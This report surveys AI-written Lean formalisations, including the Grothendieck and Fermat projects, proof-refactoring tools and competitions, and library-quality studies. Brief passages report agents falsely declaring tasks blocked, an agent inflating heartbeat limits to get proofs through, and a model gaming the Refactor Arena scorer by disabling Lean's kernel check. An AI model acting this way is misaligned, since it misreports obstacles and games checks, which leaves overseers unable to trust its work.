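Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent, Claude Code, couldn't make the theorem trivial by inventing its own version of cohomology. They gave it an excerpt from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry* and told it to follow the proof there, which uses induction on the dimension. The agent could also send small lemmas to Aristotle, an automatic prover, which sometimes proved them false.

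The work began on 27 March 2026. By 4 April, after nine active days, the agent had about 5,000 lines of Lean with no `sorry`. According to Ilin and Nugent, no AI system could have done this a year earlier. Mathlib lacked much of what Hartshorne's proof relies on, so the agent had to write many definitions and supporting lemmas itself. The review was mainly about these.

One of the two authors, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, spent a week on the first review. Claude and Codex then took about two weeks to work through the resulting checklist, shorten the code, and finally clean up names and comments.

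Over the whole project, Claude took 31,529 turns in 270 sessions. This would have cost about $13,000 at the published API prices, although the project used a $200 subscription. About $10,000 of that was for rereading text already in the model's cache, because each step reloads Lean files, error messages and nearby library code. The $13,000 estimate excludes Codex and the expert's week of work.

### Raising the time limit instead of splitting the proof

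For several days during the first phase, the project didn't compile reliably. Whenever a proof mentioned cohomology, Lean had to search for certain facts about structure, and the search kept exceeding its heartbeat limit. The agent first tried raising the limit from the usual 200,000 to values as high as 12.8 million, but the project still didn't compile reliably.

One of the authors then told the agent to keep going until everything compiled with the default limit of 200,000. When the agent removed the higher limits, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from 3 to 24, which suggests that around 20 steps had worked only with the higher limits. The agent recovered by storing the results of the searches so that Lean didn't have to repeat them, and by splitting large proofs into named lemmas. From then on, it had a rule never to exceed the default.

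The higher limits would have left the proofs valid but fragile. Splitting the proofs makes them easier to repair, because a later change may break one short lemma instead of a long proof.

During long runs, the agents also tended to declare a task blocked or blame a gap in Mathlib, so the authors eventually wrote in the prompts that the agents weren't allowed to say they were blocked.

### What the two reviews found

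The second review found clear progress in some parts of the code and almost none in others:

| Part of the code | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Confusing names and no clear organisation | Fixed |
| Definitions | Dozens of needlessly specific ones | No noticeable improvement |
| Theorem statements | Only as general as this proof needed | All requested changes made, but few useful ones beyond those |
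| API | Proofs kept unfolding definitions | Later files cleaner, but the API itself bloated |
| Proofs | Long runs of intermediate steps | Better, though some files were still hard to read |

The agents handled specific requests well. Several theorems in the first version applied only to short exact sequences (a standard way of relating three sheaves) that came from one construction, although they were true for all short exact sequences. The agents generalised them when the reviewer asked. In other places, an agent had set out to prove x = y, noticed that it needed only "if x = 0, then y = 0", and proved that instead. The agents fixed these too, even when it meant reorganising a lot of code. But when the reviewer asked them to look for similar cases themselves, they found hardly any worth changing.

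When the reviewer asked for a proper API for cohomology, the agents carried out the request but missed its purpose. Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but few lemmas about it, so the agents' earlier proofs had repeatedly unfolded the definition. The agents put the lemmas into one file, and the later proofs became much cleaner. However, whenever a proof needed a new fact about cohomology, they added another lemma to that file, and most of these were useful only for that proof. The file grew to almost 800 lines. A human designer would have looked for a small set of basic properties from which users could derive the rest. The agents did better with the API for dimension, a much simpler concept.

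Ilin and Nugent think the difference depends on how easily an agent can tell when a task is finished. A program can check that an old name no longer appears or that a theorem has a weaker assumption, but whether an API is good depends on proofs that nobody has written yet. They recommend that experts spend their limited time on definitions, theorem statements and overall organisation, and leave narrow, checkable changes to agents.

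These are one reviewer's judgements about one theorem. The reviewer had helped run the project and knew which version was which. The models date from spring 2026 and newer ones have replaced them, so a current agent might design better definitions. Both reviews and the project's logs have been published, so the experiment would be fairly easy to repeat.

### Why definitions matter more than proofs

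The reviewer considered only one of the agent's 62 definitions well made. This was `TopCat.closedIncl`, the inclusion of a closed subset into a space. Mathlib already had the same construction for open subsets, and the agent probably copied its API.

Some of the other 61 were just new names for existing things. One stood for the statement that n is less than the dimension of X, which is shorter to write out. Names like this get in the way because `simp` decides what to do from the form of the goal. The same thing can happen with `twice`:

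```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := twice n

example (a b : Nat) : double (a + b) = double a + double b := by
  simp only [twice_add]   -- fails, because the goal doesn't mention twice
```

Here `double` is the same function as `twice`, but `simp` can't use the lemmas about `twice` until someone unfolds `double`. With `abbrev` instead of `def`, `simp` could use them without this step. The agent made this mistake when it used `def` to give Mathlib's `Order.height` a second name, and it then had to unfold that name each time it used Mathlib's theorems.

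Other definitions were too narrow. Part of the proof uses finitely generated subsheaves, which are generated by finitely many elements. The agent defined these only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space, which was all it needed. But the construction also makes sense for sheaves of rings, and for sheaves on sites, which generalise topological spaces. Anyone who later needs one of these would have to write a more general definition, prove that it agrees with the agent's version in the special case, and transfer each existing theorem to it. Ilin and Nugent warn that this is often harder than starting again. A human library author would normally define the general construction first and derive the special case from it.

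An ugly proof causes much less trouble, because someone can replace a 300-line proof with a three-line one without touching anything else. Replacing a definition affects every statement that mentions it and can break any proof that unfolds it. PUMPKIN Pi couldn't make these updates automatically in the subsheaf example, because the narrow and general definitions aren't equivalent.

Reusable definitions matter for results that people plan to extend, even if an agent can produce the whole development in nine days and another agent can write new definitions. Each fresh start brings its own definitions, which can make the results incompatible, as with Isabelle's two definitions of a ring. Even within this one project, the agent wrote two essentially identical definitions under different names, and a third that duplicated one already in Mathlib. Reuse matters less for a result that nobody plans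 to extend, and Ilin and Nugent accept that code with many overly specific lemmas can be useful in a large archive that agents search for facts.

### Shorter proofs that take longer to check

Researchers have built several systems to tidy AI-written proofs automatically. Such a system needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and length is the easiest thing to measure.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to shorten Lean proofs, using Lean to check each attempt. The system generates many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from there. After eight rounds, it had shortened 194 AI-written proofs from miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, by 88% on average. On 75 longer proofs from PutnamBench, which uses problems from an undergraduate competition, the average cut was 57%. One proof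 went from 1,097 tokens to 76.

Most of the shortened proofs were also faster to check. On miniF2F, 114 of the 194 ran more than 10% faster, but a few became much slower. One problem gives two whole numbers m and n with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, and asks for a proof that m + n ≥ 72. The original proof went through the 71 possible values of m and used a quick arithmetic check to rule out 69 of them. The shortened proof left out that check and tried every combination of m and n, and the running time rose from 4.9 to 74.6 seconds.

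Gu and colleagues then had the system keep the candidate with the fewest heartbeats instead of the shortest. None of the miniF2F proofs became slower, and they were still 81% shorter on average. They also had another model try to repair shortened proofs that had failed. It fixed 62% of the failures on miniF2F, but the repaired proofs were often longer than the originals. A library that relies on automatic repair could therefore become more bloated with each update.

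Lu and colleagues' *Lean Refactor* uses an existing language model without further training. It gives the model suggestions from a collection of 9,237 refactoring strategies, each with an estimate of how much checking time it saves and a list of compatible Lean versions. Depending on the user's aim, the system can favour strategies that make a proof shorter or faster to check.

When optimising for length, *Lean Refactor* shortened the miniF2F proofs by 88% and the PutnamBench proofs by 70%. It shortened proofs from four research projects, which depend much more on other parts of the library, by 20 to 34%. However, the miniF2F proofs took about twice as long to check, as measured by the average percentage change. A few extreme cases caused this, since a proof that becomes ten times slower counts as −900%, while no proof can improve by more than 100%. Checking still took about 1.5 seconds less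 per proof on average. When the system prioritised faster strategies, checking time fell by 30% on average.

One of the paper's examples shows how a longer proof can be faster. Four whole numbers satisfy

ab + a + b = 524, bc + b + c = 146, cd + c + d = 104,

and their product is 8!. The task is to prove that a − d = 10. The short proof tries every value of b up to 525 and runs expensive tactics on each. The long proof first rewrites the equations as

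(a + 1)(b + 1) = 525, (b + 1)(c + 1) = 147, (c + 1)(d + 1) = 105.

Now b + 1 divides both 525 and 147, so it divides 21, which leaves only four possibilities. This version takes more than 130 lines, but Lean checks it over 20 times faster.

### A competition for better proofs

The Lean Refactor Arena, a competition at a workshop of the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, rewards both length and speed. Entrants receive 60 theorems with working proofs, many from large Lean projects, and try to improve the proofs without changing the statements. If the original proof has T tokens and uses B heartbeats, and the new one has t tokens and uses h heartbeats, the score is

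S = (L + H + C) / 3, where L = 100(1 − t/T) and H = 100(1 − h/B).

C is the percentage of the listed Lean versions on which the new proof works. The original proofs score 33.33 because they work on every version but save no tokens or heartbeats. Saving one token adds as much to the score as saving B/T heartbeats.

*Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) describes an entry that scored 86.31 and came eighth among entries that used commercial models, the best of which scored 92.57. The rules capped spending on model calls at $3 per theorem. One OpenAI model did the early work, a cheaper one took over later, and a Google model suggested final edits. A program kept a new proof only if it passed Lean's check and improved the measured score. Fixed rewriting rules, which need no language model, then made further small improvements. The final proofs had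 on average 77% fewer tokens and used 82% fewer heartbeats, and all of them worked on every listed version.

For one theorem about a type checker, Cheng compares the original with the results of two entries, one using commercial models and the other an open one:

| Proof | Tokens | Heartbeats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 209 | 17,562 | 33.33 |
| Open model | 23 | 2,973 | 90.69 |
| Commercial models | 25 | 1,657 | 92.86 |

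For this theorem, one token counts as much as 17,562/209 ≈ 84 heartbeats, so the proof that is two tokens longer ranks higher. Both new proofs use a form of induction that follows the type checker's definition, which is an improvement on the original 41-line proof.

Other changes only exploit how the competition measures proofs. The token counter treats a dotted name such as `t.2.1` as a single token, so replacing three clear names with dotted ones can improve the score. One of Cheng's rules makes the proof refer to assumptions by Lean's automatically generated names. This saves tokens but makes the proof more fragile, and the score reflects that fragility only if the names differ between the listed versions. The open model also found a setting that turns off Lean's kernel check. Cheng tried it on four theorems, and the competition's scoring system accepted the entry and scored it 87.13,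 up from 86.24 without the setting. Cheng then withdrew the entry.

The competition doesn't test whether a proof is useful for later work. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the winner among entries using open models, which had a self-reported score of 82.18. The entry's prompt allows helper steps inside a proof but forbids new lemmas outside it, where other proofs could use them. Lean Refactor Arena's *Contributing* page asks for theorems whose statements have stayed the same across several Lean versions. Entrants therefore can't get credit for generalising a theorem or replacing a poor definition.

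### Turning parts of a proof into lemmas

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, took a different approach, closer to what a Mathlib reviewer might ask for. Their system doesn't aim for any particular length or speed. It works in four phases, each with a fresh agent session:

1. Find parts of the proof that could stand alone, and turn each into a separate theorem.
2. Group similar parts and design more general lemmas to replace them.
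3. Prove the new lemmas.
4. Rewrite the original proof to use them.

For example, a proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s for two sets has two halves. One shows that every element of s ∩ t is in t ∩ s, and the other shows the reverse. The first phase turns these halves into two theorems, and the second phase can replace both with one lemma that holds for any two sets.

Fu and colleagues tested Proof-Refactor on 96 AI-written proofs from PutnamBench and 12 from the 2025 Putnam competition, and compared it with Claude Code using a ready-made refactoring command. A language model graded the results for qualities such as structure, reuse and readability. On PutnamBench, the average grade was 4.19 for Proof-Refactor and 3.75 for Claude Code. The largest gain was in the grade for the statements of new lemmas, which rose from 3.46 to 4.14. The proofs became only 6.5% shorter in words, so a measure based on length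 would have shown little improvement.

The grades depend heavily on the model that gave them. In a check on 28 problems, the model agreed with human reviewers about which version was better 75% of the time. Competition problems are also an odd test of reuse, since nobody is likely to build on their lemmas. The system can add lemmas but doesn't change existing definitions, so it couldn't have fixed the narrow definition of a finitely generated subsheaf.

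### Grading single proofs

Ilin and Nugent's agents lacked a way to tell when their code needed more work, which a reliable automatic grader could provide. But nobody has an objective, easily computed measure of proof quality, and Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own benchmark in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They mostly rely on language models as judges, and in their independent human check, one person assessed only 22 pairs of proofs for each quality.

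*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) instead uses decisions by Mathlib's reviewers. The test has 218 theorems and definitions that changed between the first version of a pull request and the accepted version. A model with access to the library grades each version separately for its use of existing results, choice of tactics, structure, statement and style. It passes if it gives the accepted version the higher grade. In one case, the first version of a proof rebuilt a result that Mathlib already had, and the accepted version used that result in a single line. All six models gave this accepted version the higher grade every time.

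Overall, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the reviewers on 80.8% of the pairs and cost $1.39 per pair. The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed on 63.5% and cost about three cents per pair. Claude Sonnet 5 had helped choose the pairs by picking out revisions with significant differences, which may have given it an advantage.

These results look much better than those from MathlibPR, where an agent approved almost every contribution, but the task here is easier. A judge can usually pick the better of two versions even if it can't reliably judge whether either is good enough to merge. The grades are also unstable. When Caldwell reran the same model on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of the verdicts changed. An agent that keeps revising its code until the grade goes up might therefore stop at a lucky grade without having improved the code.

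Caldwell's test also excludes revisions that introduced a new theorem or definition, so it can't show whether a judge would have noticed that most of the 62 definitions in the Grothendieck project were unnecessary or too narrow.

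## Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, and how AI-written libraries are built

Over eleven days in August 2026, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n > 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The Lean proof is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, which it builds on. Four months earlier, agents had finished the first version of the Grothendieck proof, which was about 5,000 lines long.

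The statement of its main theorem is easy to check by eye because it uses only natural numbers, addition and powers, and none of the agents' own definitions. The rest of the library is much harder for a person to inspect or change.

### A shared graph of statements

The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, although their work still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng also works at Anthropic.

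*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform divides up a large proof. Each theorem's statement has its own file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. An agent submits a proof in a separate file, as a theorem called `solution`, and the platform checks that its statement matches the original exactly and that it contains no `sorry`. An agent can also submit a disproof.

A proof may import statements that nobody has proved yet. With `twice`, the two files might look like this:

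```lean
-- statement file, still open
theorem twice_add (m n : Nat) : twice (m + n) = twice m + twice n := by
  sorry

-- proof file for a different theorem, which imports the file above
theorem solution (a b c : Nat) :
    twice (a + b + c) = twice a + twice b + twice c := by
  rw [twice_add, twice_add]
```

The second file has no `sorry` of its own, so the platform accepts it on condition that someone proves `twice_add`. When an agent does, the platform marks both theorems as proved. The theorems form a graph in which each theorem points to the ones its proof uses. An agent can work on any open statement without compiling the rest.

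This only works if statements don't change, so Prove2Me doesn't let anyone edit a statement after posting it. If a statement turns out to be false, someone has to post a new one. In another project on the platform, one agent built a proof on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition and posted the corrected lemma under a new name, and that part of the proof then worked.

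The ban on editing also prevents drift. Each statement belongs to an environment with a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib, so Mathlib's definitions can't change either. But nobody can improve a statement in place, so generalising a definition means posting a new one, along with new statements for all the theorems about it. The environments are isolated, and Chen and colleagues describe no way of moving proved theorems between them, so a library on the platform avoids breakage by staying on an old version.

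People review only a small part of each project. Before work starts, someone has to confirm the main theorem, its definitions and the most important lemmas one by one. To help people who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original source translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics for comparison. Agents can then add any number of further lemmas without human review. A badly chosen lemma may waste effort, but it can't change what the main theorem means.

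Large libraries no longer require a large budget either. Chen and colleagues report that six agents formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms in 151,000 lines of Lean. The work took 13 days and used consumer subscriptions that cost $400 in total.

### Eleven days in August

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Work began on 7 August, and the agents proved the last open statement at 10 pm on 17 August. People sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics or Lean beyond the statement of the main theorem. Dozens of agents produced about six billion tokens of output. They all ran on an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

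The proof follows a simplified 1995 version of Wiles's argument. One can use a supposed solution of Fermat's equation to construct a Frey curve, an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) with very strange properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Ken Ribet then yields a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, so the supposed solution can't exist either.

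The version that Anthropic checked in August has 29,511 theorems in the graph. The proof files contain about 533,000 further lemmas, an average of 18 per theorem. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are generated boilerplate.

Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. On the ninth day, an agent found an error in one statement shortly after 10 am. The agents corrected it and had proved everything in that branch by 1 pm. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned about one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent had tried to write a proof.

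Such mistakes wasted time but couldn't make the main theorem false, since Lean doesn't accept a proof of a false statement. Two outside checking tools later confirmed the finished proof. A true intermediate statement can still be of little use to anyone else if its assumptions are too narrow or it relies on an unusual definition. Neither the agents' review for truth nor Lean's check solves that problem.

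### Building and reading it

Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem, with £1 million of funding over five years. Anthropic gave Buzzard access to a machine with 96 processor cores and about 500 GB of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard's blog post about the result, reports that the proof compiled and passed the check, but took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Even on that machine, Lean was sometimes slow to jump between files, and Buzzard found it easier to explore the proof in web pages that Anthropic supplied.

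Anthropic reports that a clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory. If that is 20 times Mathlib's build time, Mathlib would take about 18 minutes on the same machine. The proof has fewer than six times as many lines as Mathlib, so at that ratio its average line takes more than three times as long to check as Mathlib's.

It is also split into more and shorter files. Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib, with a median length of 63 lines instead of 186. Ullrich says this is probably because Prove2Me gives each interesting theorem its own file and keeps proofs separate from statements. Two files for each of the 29,511 theorems would make 59,022, nearly the whole total.

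About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude how the proof compared with Buzzard's project and what might keep it out of Mathlib. Anthropic published the answer, which contains most of the available figures on how hard the proof would be to maintain. Claude was measuring its own work, but the code is public, so others can check the figures.

One of its main findings is duplication. About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines in these files are exact copies of declarations found elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

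Much of this comes from how the agents worked. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, says that without a shared graph the agents duplicated each other's work. The graph lets agents find and reuse the theorems in it, but the 533,000 smaller lemmas are in separate proof files, so an agent that needs one has to copy it or prove it again.

Duplication makes maintenance easier when someone wants to change one copy without affecting any other proof. But if a new version of Mathlib breaks the lemma that appears in 300 files, Lean reports 300 errors instead of one. A script could fix identical copies together, though copies that agents have adapted to different proofs may need separate fixes.

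### What one upgrade took

The proof has been through at least one bump. Claude's assessment gives these figures for the move from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib:

| Proof files | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 29,511 | 100% |
| Changed during the upgrade | 7,620 | 26% |
| Needed individual repair | 5,672 | 19% |

The other 1,948 changed files presumably needed only edits that a script could make. Anthropic doesn't say how long the repairs took or how many tokens they used.

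The 19% failure rate counts proof files, each of which contains many lemmas. If every repaired file had a single broken item, about 1% of the roughly 562,500 theorems and lemmas would have broken over three monthly releases. That is about a third of a percent per release, more than three times the rate in the earlier example, where one proof in a thousand broke at each bump. Repairing the files by hand would be unrealistic, because a person who fixed one every ten minutes would need about 945 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work, for three months' worth of changes.

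The repair work suits a large team of agents. On Prove2Me, a proof depends only on the statements of the theorems it uses, so a broken proof doesn't stop others from compiling. Once any broken definitions and statements are fixed, agents can repair thousands of proofs at the same time, whereas Mathlib's maintainers have to work through the files in import order.

The files already include some protection against breakage. Generated preambles, which make up 31% of the proof's bytes, switch off particular instances and `simp` lemmas so that each proof always sees the same environment. In the earlier example, a new `simp` lemma called `twice_eq` broke a proof in another file. A preamble could prevent that with this line:

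```lean
attribute [-simp] twice_eq
```

This keeps additions elsewhere in the library from changing what `simp` does. It doesn't help when Lean changes how `simp` itself works, or when Mathlib renames a lemma that the proof mentions. The preamble also depends on names in the library, because it has to list what it switches off.

High time limits are a further weakness. About 11,700 files set their own heartbeat limits, some as high as 400 million, which is 2,000 times Lean's default of 200,000, and some files have no limit. The default for the whole project is already 20 times Lean's. Mathlib has only five lines that set a limit, each for a single declaration. Ilin and Nugent made the agents in the Grothendieck project keep to the default, but nobody seems to have done so here. With such high limits, a proof can become many times slower after an upgrade and still pass, so the build time could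 grow considerably without producing an error.

There seems to be no published report of a later upgrade. Newer versions of Lean have come out since then, and by November 2026 other AI-written libraries were using a release candidate of version 4.36. Buzzard told Anthropic that the run shows AI formalisations "are now robust enough to be built upon", because the proof has many layers. The agents built thousands of theorems on top of each other's work in eleven days, but on fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib. The single upgrade is the only evidence so far of how well the layers keep working when those versions change.

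### Theorems too narrow to reuse

Anthropic says the proof "is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". Some of the problems are easy to fix. Over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, the names of smaller lemmas are machine-generated, and there are no comments. The agents had written notes, but these mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping, so Anthropic removed them before publication. Anyone repairing a broken proof has to work out its idea from the Lean code.

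A more serious problem is that the proof establishes famous theorems by Ribet, Barry Mazur and others only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Its documentation warns against citing any of these special cases as formalisations of the general results.

In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare parts of the mathematical literature with the Lean code, and a second agent check the first one's report. The comparison found no mathematical errors, but many intermediate results in the Lean code were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions.

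For example, mathematicians often define a modular elliptic curve as one with a suitable map to it from another curve, called a modular curve. The Lean definition instead requires a modular form whose coefficients match certain numbers computed from the elliptic curve. The two definitions are known to be equivalent, but Asher's audit found no Lean proof connecting them. To get the map from the Lean theorem, someone would first have to formalise that connection.

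Another definition applies only to Frey curves that come from a supposed solution of Fermat's equation. The finished proof shows there are no solutions, so no such curves exist. A theorem that assumes such a curve exists is still valid, and was essential to the argument, but nobody can apply it to an actual curve.

None of this weakens the main theorem, whose statement doesn't use these definitions. A careless repair that narrowed an intermediate result further wouldn't weaken it either, as long as the rest of the proof still worked. The maintainers could even leave the proof on its old version of Lean indefinitely if people wanted only Fermat's Last Theorem. Upkeep matters to people who want to use the proof's modular curves or Galois representations in new work, because they need those definitions to be general and to work with current Mathlib.

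Claude's assessment suggests that people could develop some of this material for Mathlib, using the existing files as a reference instead of copying them. Buzzard's project already does something similar by moving general results into Mathlib as it goes. Buzzard still plans to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

### Comparing AI-written and human-written libraries

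The Fermat proof is an extreme case because the agents wrote it to prove a single theorem. In *Lean Census* (November 2026), Asher and Pellegrino studied libraries with broader aims. They excluded the Fermat proof, which takes a lot of computation to build and analyse, along with other projects aimed at one theorem.

The study compares six libraries with Mathlib. Two of them are CSLib, which covers computer science, and PhysLib, which covers physics. People review every contribution to CSLib and to the parts of PhysLib that the study includes. AI systems wrote the other four. FormalFrontier is a collection of 44 libraries based on textbooks and research papers. CSLib Frontier extends CSLib, and Meta's Atlas covers material from dozens of textbooks. Tau Ceti, where AI systems also review the contributions, is the largest, with nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib.

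The main measures are:

- **Inline claims:** intermediate facts that a proof states and proves for itself, using the tactics `have` or `suffices`. No other proof can use them.
- **Text used once:** the share of the source text in declarations that exactly one other declaration in the library uses.
- **Instances:** the share of declarations that register a type as having some structure, such as the integers being a ring.
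- **Private declarations:** the share that other files can't use.
- **Explicit arguments:** the share of theorems with at least three arguments that a user has to supply by hand.

| Library | Lines | Inline claims per theorem | Theorems with an inline claim | Text used once | Instances | Private | Three or more explicit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2,358,000 | 0.21 | 10% | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
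| CSLib | 49,000 | 0.31 | 15% | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% |
| PhysLib | 207,000 | 0.64 | 21% | 43% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% |
| FormalFrontier (AI) | 713,000 | 0.81 | 25% | 37% | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% |
| Tau Ceti (AI) | 6,500,000 | 0.89 | 30% | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% |
| CSLib Frontier (AI) | 1,836,000 | 1.61 | 37% | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% |
| Atlas (AI) | 1,805,000 | 3.22 | 49% | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% |

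The AI-written libraries fall outside the human-written range on every measure except the share of text used once, which is higher in PhysLib than in either FormalFrontier or Tau Ceti. The median proof is also longer in the AI-written libraries, at 22 to 49 tokens compared with 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. The AI-written libraries also vary a lot among themselves. For example, Atlas has almost four times as many inline claims per theorem as FormalFrontier.

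### How these traits could affect upkeep

Asher and Pellegrino didn't study breakage, and most of these traits could make maintenance either harder or easier. Inline claims are a good example:

```lean
theorem twice_add_four (a b c d : Nat) :
    twice ((a + b) + (c + d)) = (twice a + twice b) + (twice c + twice d) := by
  have h : ∀ m n : Nat, twice (m + n) = twice m + twice n := by
    intro m n
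    unfold twice
    omega
  rw [h, h, h]
```

The claim `h` repeats `twice_add`. If ten proofs each contain their own copy and someone changes `twice` in a way that breaks the argument, all ten need repair, whereas one repair would be enough if they all used the lemma. But an inline claim also records what the author expected to be true at that point. When it fails, whoever repairs the proof knows exactly what to prove, which is much better than facing a long chain of tactics with no intermediate results. Lamport's advice to split proofs into small, clearly stated steps works for the same reason.

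A lemma that is used only once may be a step in a long argument and serve no other purpose. In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, most of these lemmas are used to prove other lemmas, forming chains. Repairing one helps only a single proof, so the work isn't shared as it is in Mathlib. But changing its statement also affects only one other declaration, while changing a widely used Mathlib definition can break proofs in many areas.

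Private declarations have a similar trade-off. Their author can rename or delete them without breaking any other file, which is also why programmers hide internal details in ordinary software. But anyone who needs the same fact in another file has to copy it, prove it again or make it public. More than a third of Atlas's declarations are private, so this may happen often.

A low share of instances probably makes a library harder to extend. Once a library registers that a new type is a ring, Mathlib's theorems about rings apply to that type automatically. Without the instance, authors have to prove special versions of those theorems and maintain them separately. But fewer instances might also mean less searching and faster builds.

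Explicit arguments create more places for a proof to break. A proof that contains `twice_add a b` has to change if someone swaps the order of the arguments or adds another before them. If Lean infers the arguments, the proof may not need to change.

Some of the less prominent figures in *Lean Census* are more favourable to AI-written libraries. Unfolding definitions makes a proof fragile. Tau Ceti and FormalFrontier have only 0.01 explicit unfoldings per theorem, the same as Mathlib, although Atlas has 0.14 and CSLib Frontier has 0.10. The median definition in Tau Ceti has five theorems about it, compared with two in Mathlib. That should make drift easier to notice, as long as those theorems determine the definition's meaning.

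The duplication in the Fermat proof also seems to be unusual. In all four AI-written libraries, only 1 or 2% of theorems have a statement that occurs twice, about the same as in Mathlib. The two studies counted different things, since the Fermat figure covers lemmas inside proof files. But the difference is so large that the duplication more likely came from the Fermat run proving each theorem in isolation than from AI authorship.

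### Purpose, age and actual breakage

Part of the difference in proof structure may come from the code's purpose. Mathlib's community also writes and reviews one-off proofs, which it keeps outside the main library in collections called Archive and Counterexamples. These have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti, and 31% of their theorems contain at least one. An author who wants a single result has little reason to turn each step into a lemma for others.

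Purpose doesn't explain everything. In the same collections, 6.4% of declarations are instances, 3.3% are private, and 19% of theorems have three or more explicit arguments. On these measures, the collections resemble the human-written libraries and not the AI-written ones. The inline claims also aren't confined to final results. In Atlas, theorems that other declarations use average 3.47 inline claims, compared with 2.17 for theorems that nothing uses.

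Age may account for more of the gap. People have been reorganising Mathlib since 2017, while the other libraries are younger and have had less maintenance. The mathematical subject also makes a difference, since inline claims per theorem vary by a factor of 17 among Mathlib's own areas. Asher and Pellegrino computed several dozen statistics and chose those that best illustrated the differences, so the main table probably makes the two groups look further apart than a random selection would. They list the rest in an appendix. With only two human-written and four AI-written libraries besides Mathlib, they don't claim to have measured the effect of AI authorship.

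Nobody has yet connected any of these measures to actual breakage. Asher and Pellegrino say it would be sensible to check whether the figures improve when someone improves a library, but they haven't done so. The Fermat upgrade offers a more direct test because it left about 21,900 proof files unchanged and required individual repairs to 5,672, all under the same new versions of Lean and Mathlib. Comparing the two groups would show whether proofs with more inline claims or explicit arguments break more often.

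## Tau Ceti: a library that AI writes, reviews and updates

In February 2026, Buzzard asked Lean users to imagine a copy of Mathlib to which AI systems keep adding valid but badly written proofs. The proofs are ten times as long as an expert's, and many of the new definitions are unnecessary and have no API. AI also does the maintenance, including version bumps, and there is enough money to keep it running. Buzzard asked, "How does it collapse, if it collapses at all?" Many people thought such a library was a bad idea, but he realised he had no coherent argument for why.

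The discussion lasted eleven days, and many of the people who build Mathlib took part. Tau Ceti, a real library of this general kind, launched five months later, in July 2026, according to Lean FRO's *About* page. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, runs it with the Mathlib Initiative. AI agents write all its mathematics, review one another's work and keep the library up to date with Mathlib, under rules that people set. Several of these rules address objections from the February discussion.

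### The argument that proofs are disposable

Buzzard considered the idea for its speed. AI can't prove theorems in the Langlands program, a large area of number theory, if Lean lacks the definitions needed to state them. He guessed that fewer than 1,000 further definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area of mathematics. Adding them to Mathlib would take several years, but adding them to a library with lower standards might take only months.

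The case for tolerating bad proofs is that later work depends only on the statements they prove, so an agent can replace any proof that breaks. In *Prediction*, a blog post about verified software, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People could then ignore AI-written code, as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces. If models keep improving, replacing a proof next year should be easier than writing it now, so there is little reason to spend time making it last.

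The cost of rewriting all 6.5 million lines of Tau Ceti is very uncertain. It would be about $17,000 at the cost per line of the bandit textbook on Prove2Me, which agents wrote on cheap subscriptions. It would be about $17 million at the cost per line of the Grothendieck project, which is counted at API prices and includes the clean-up.

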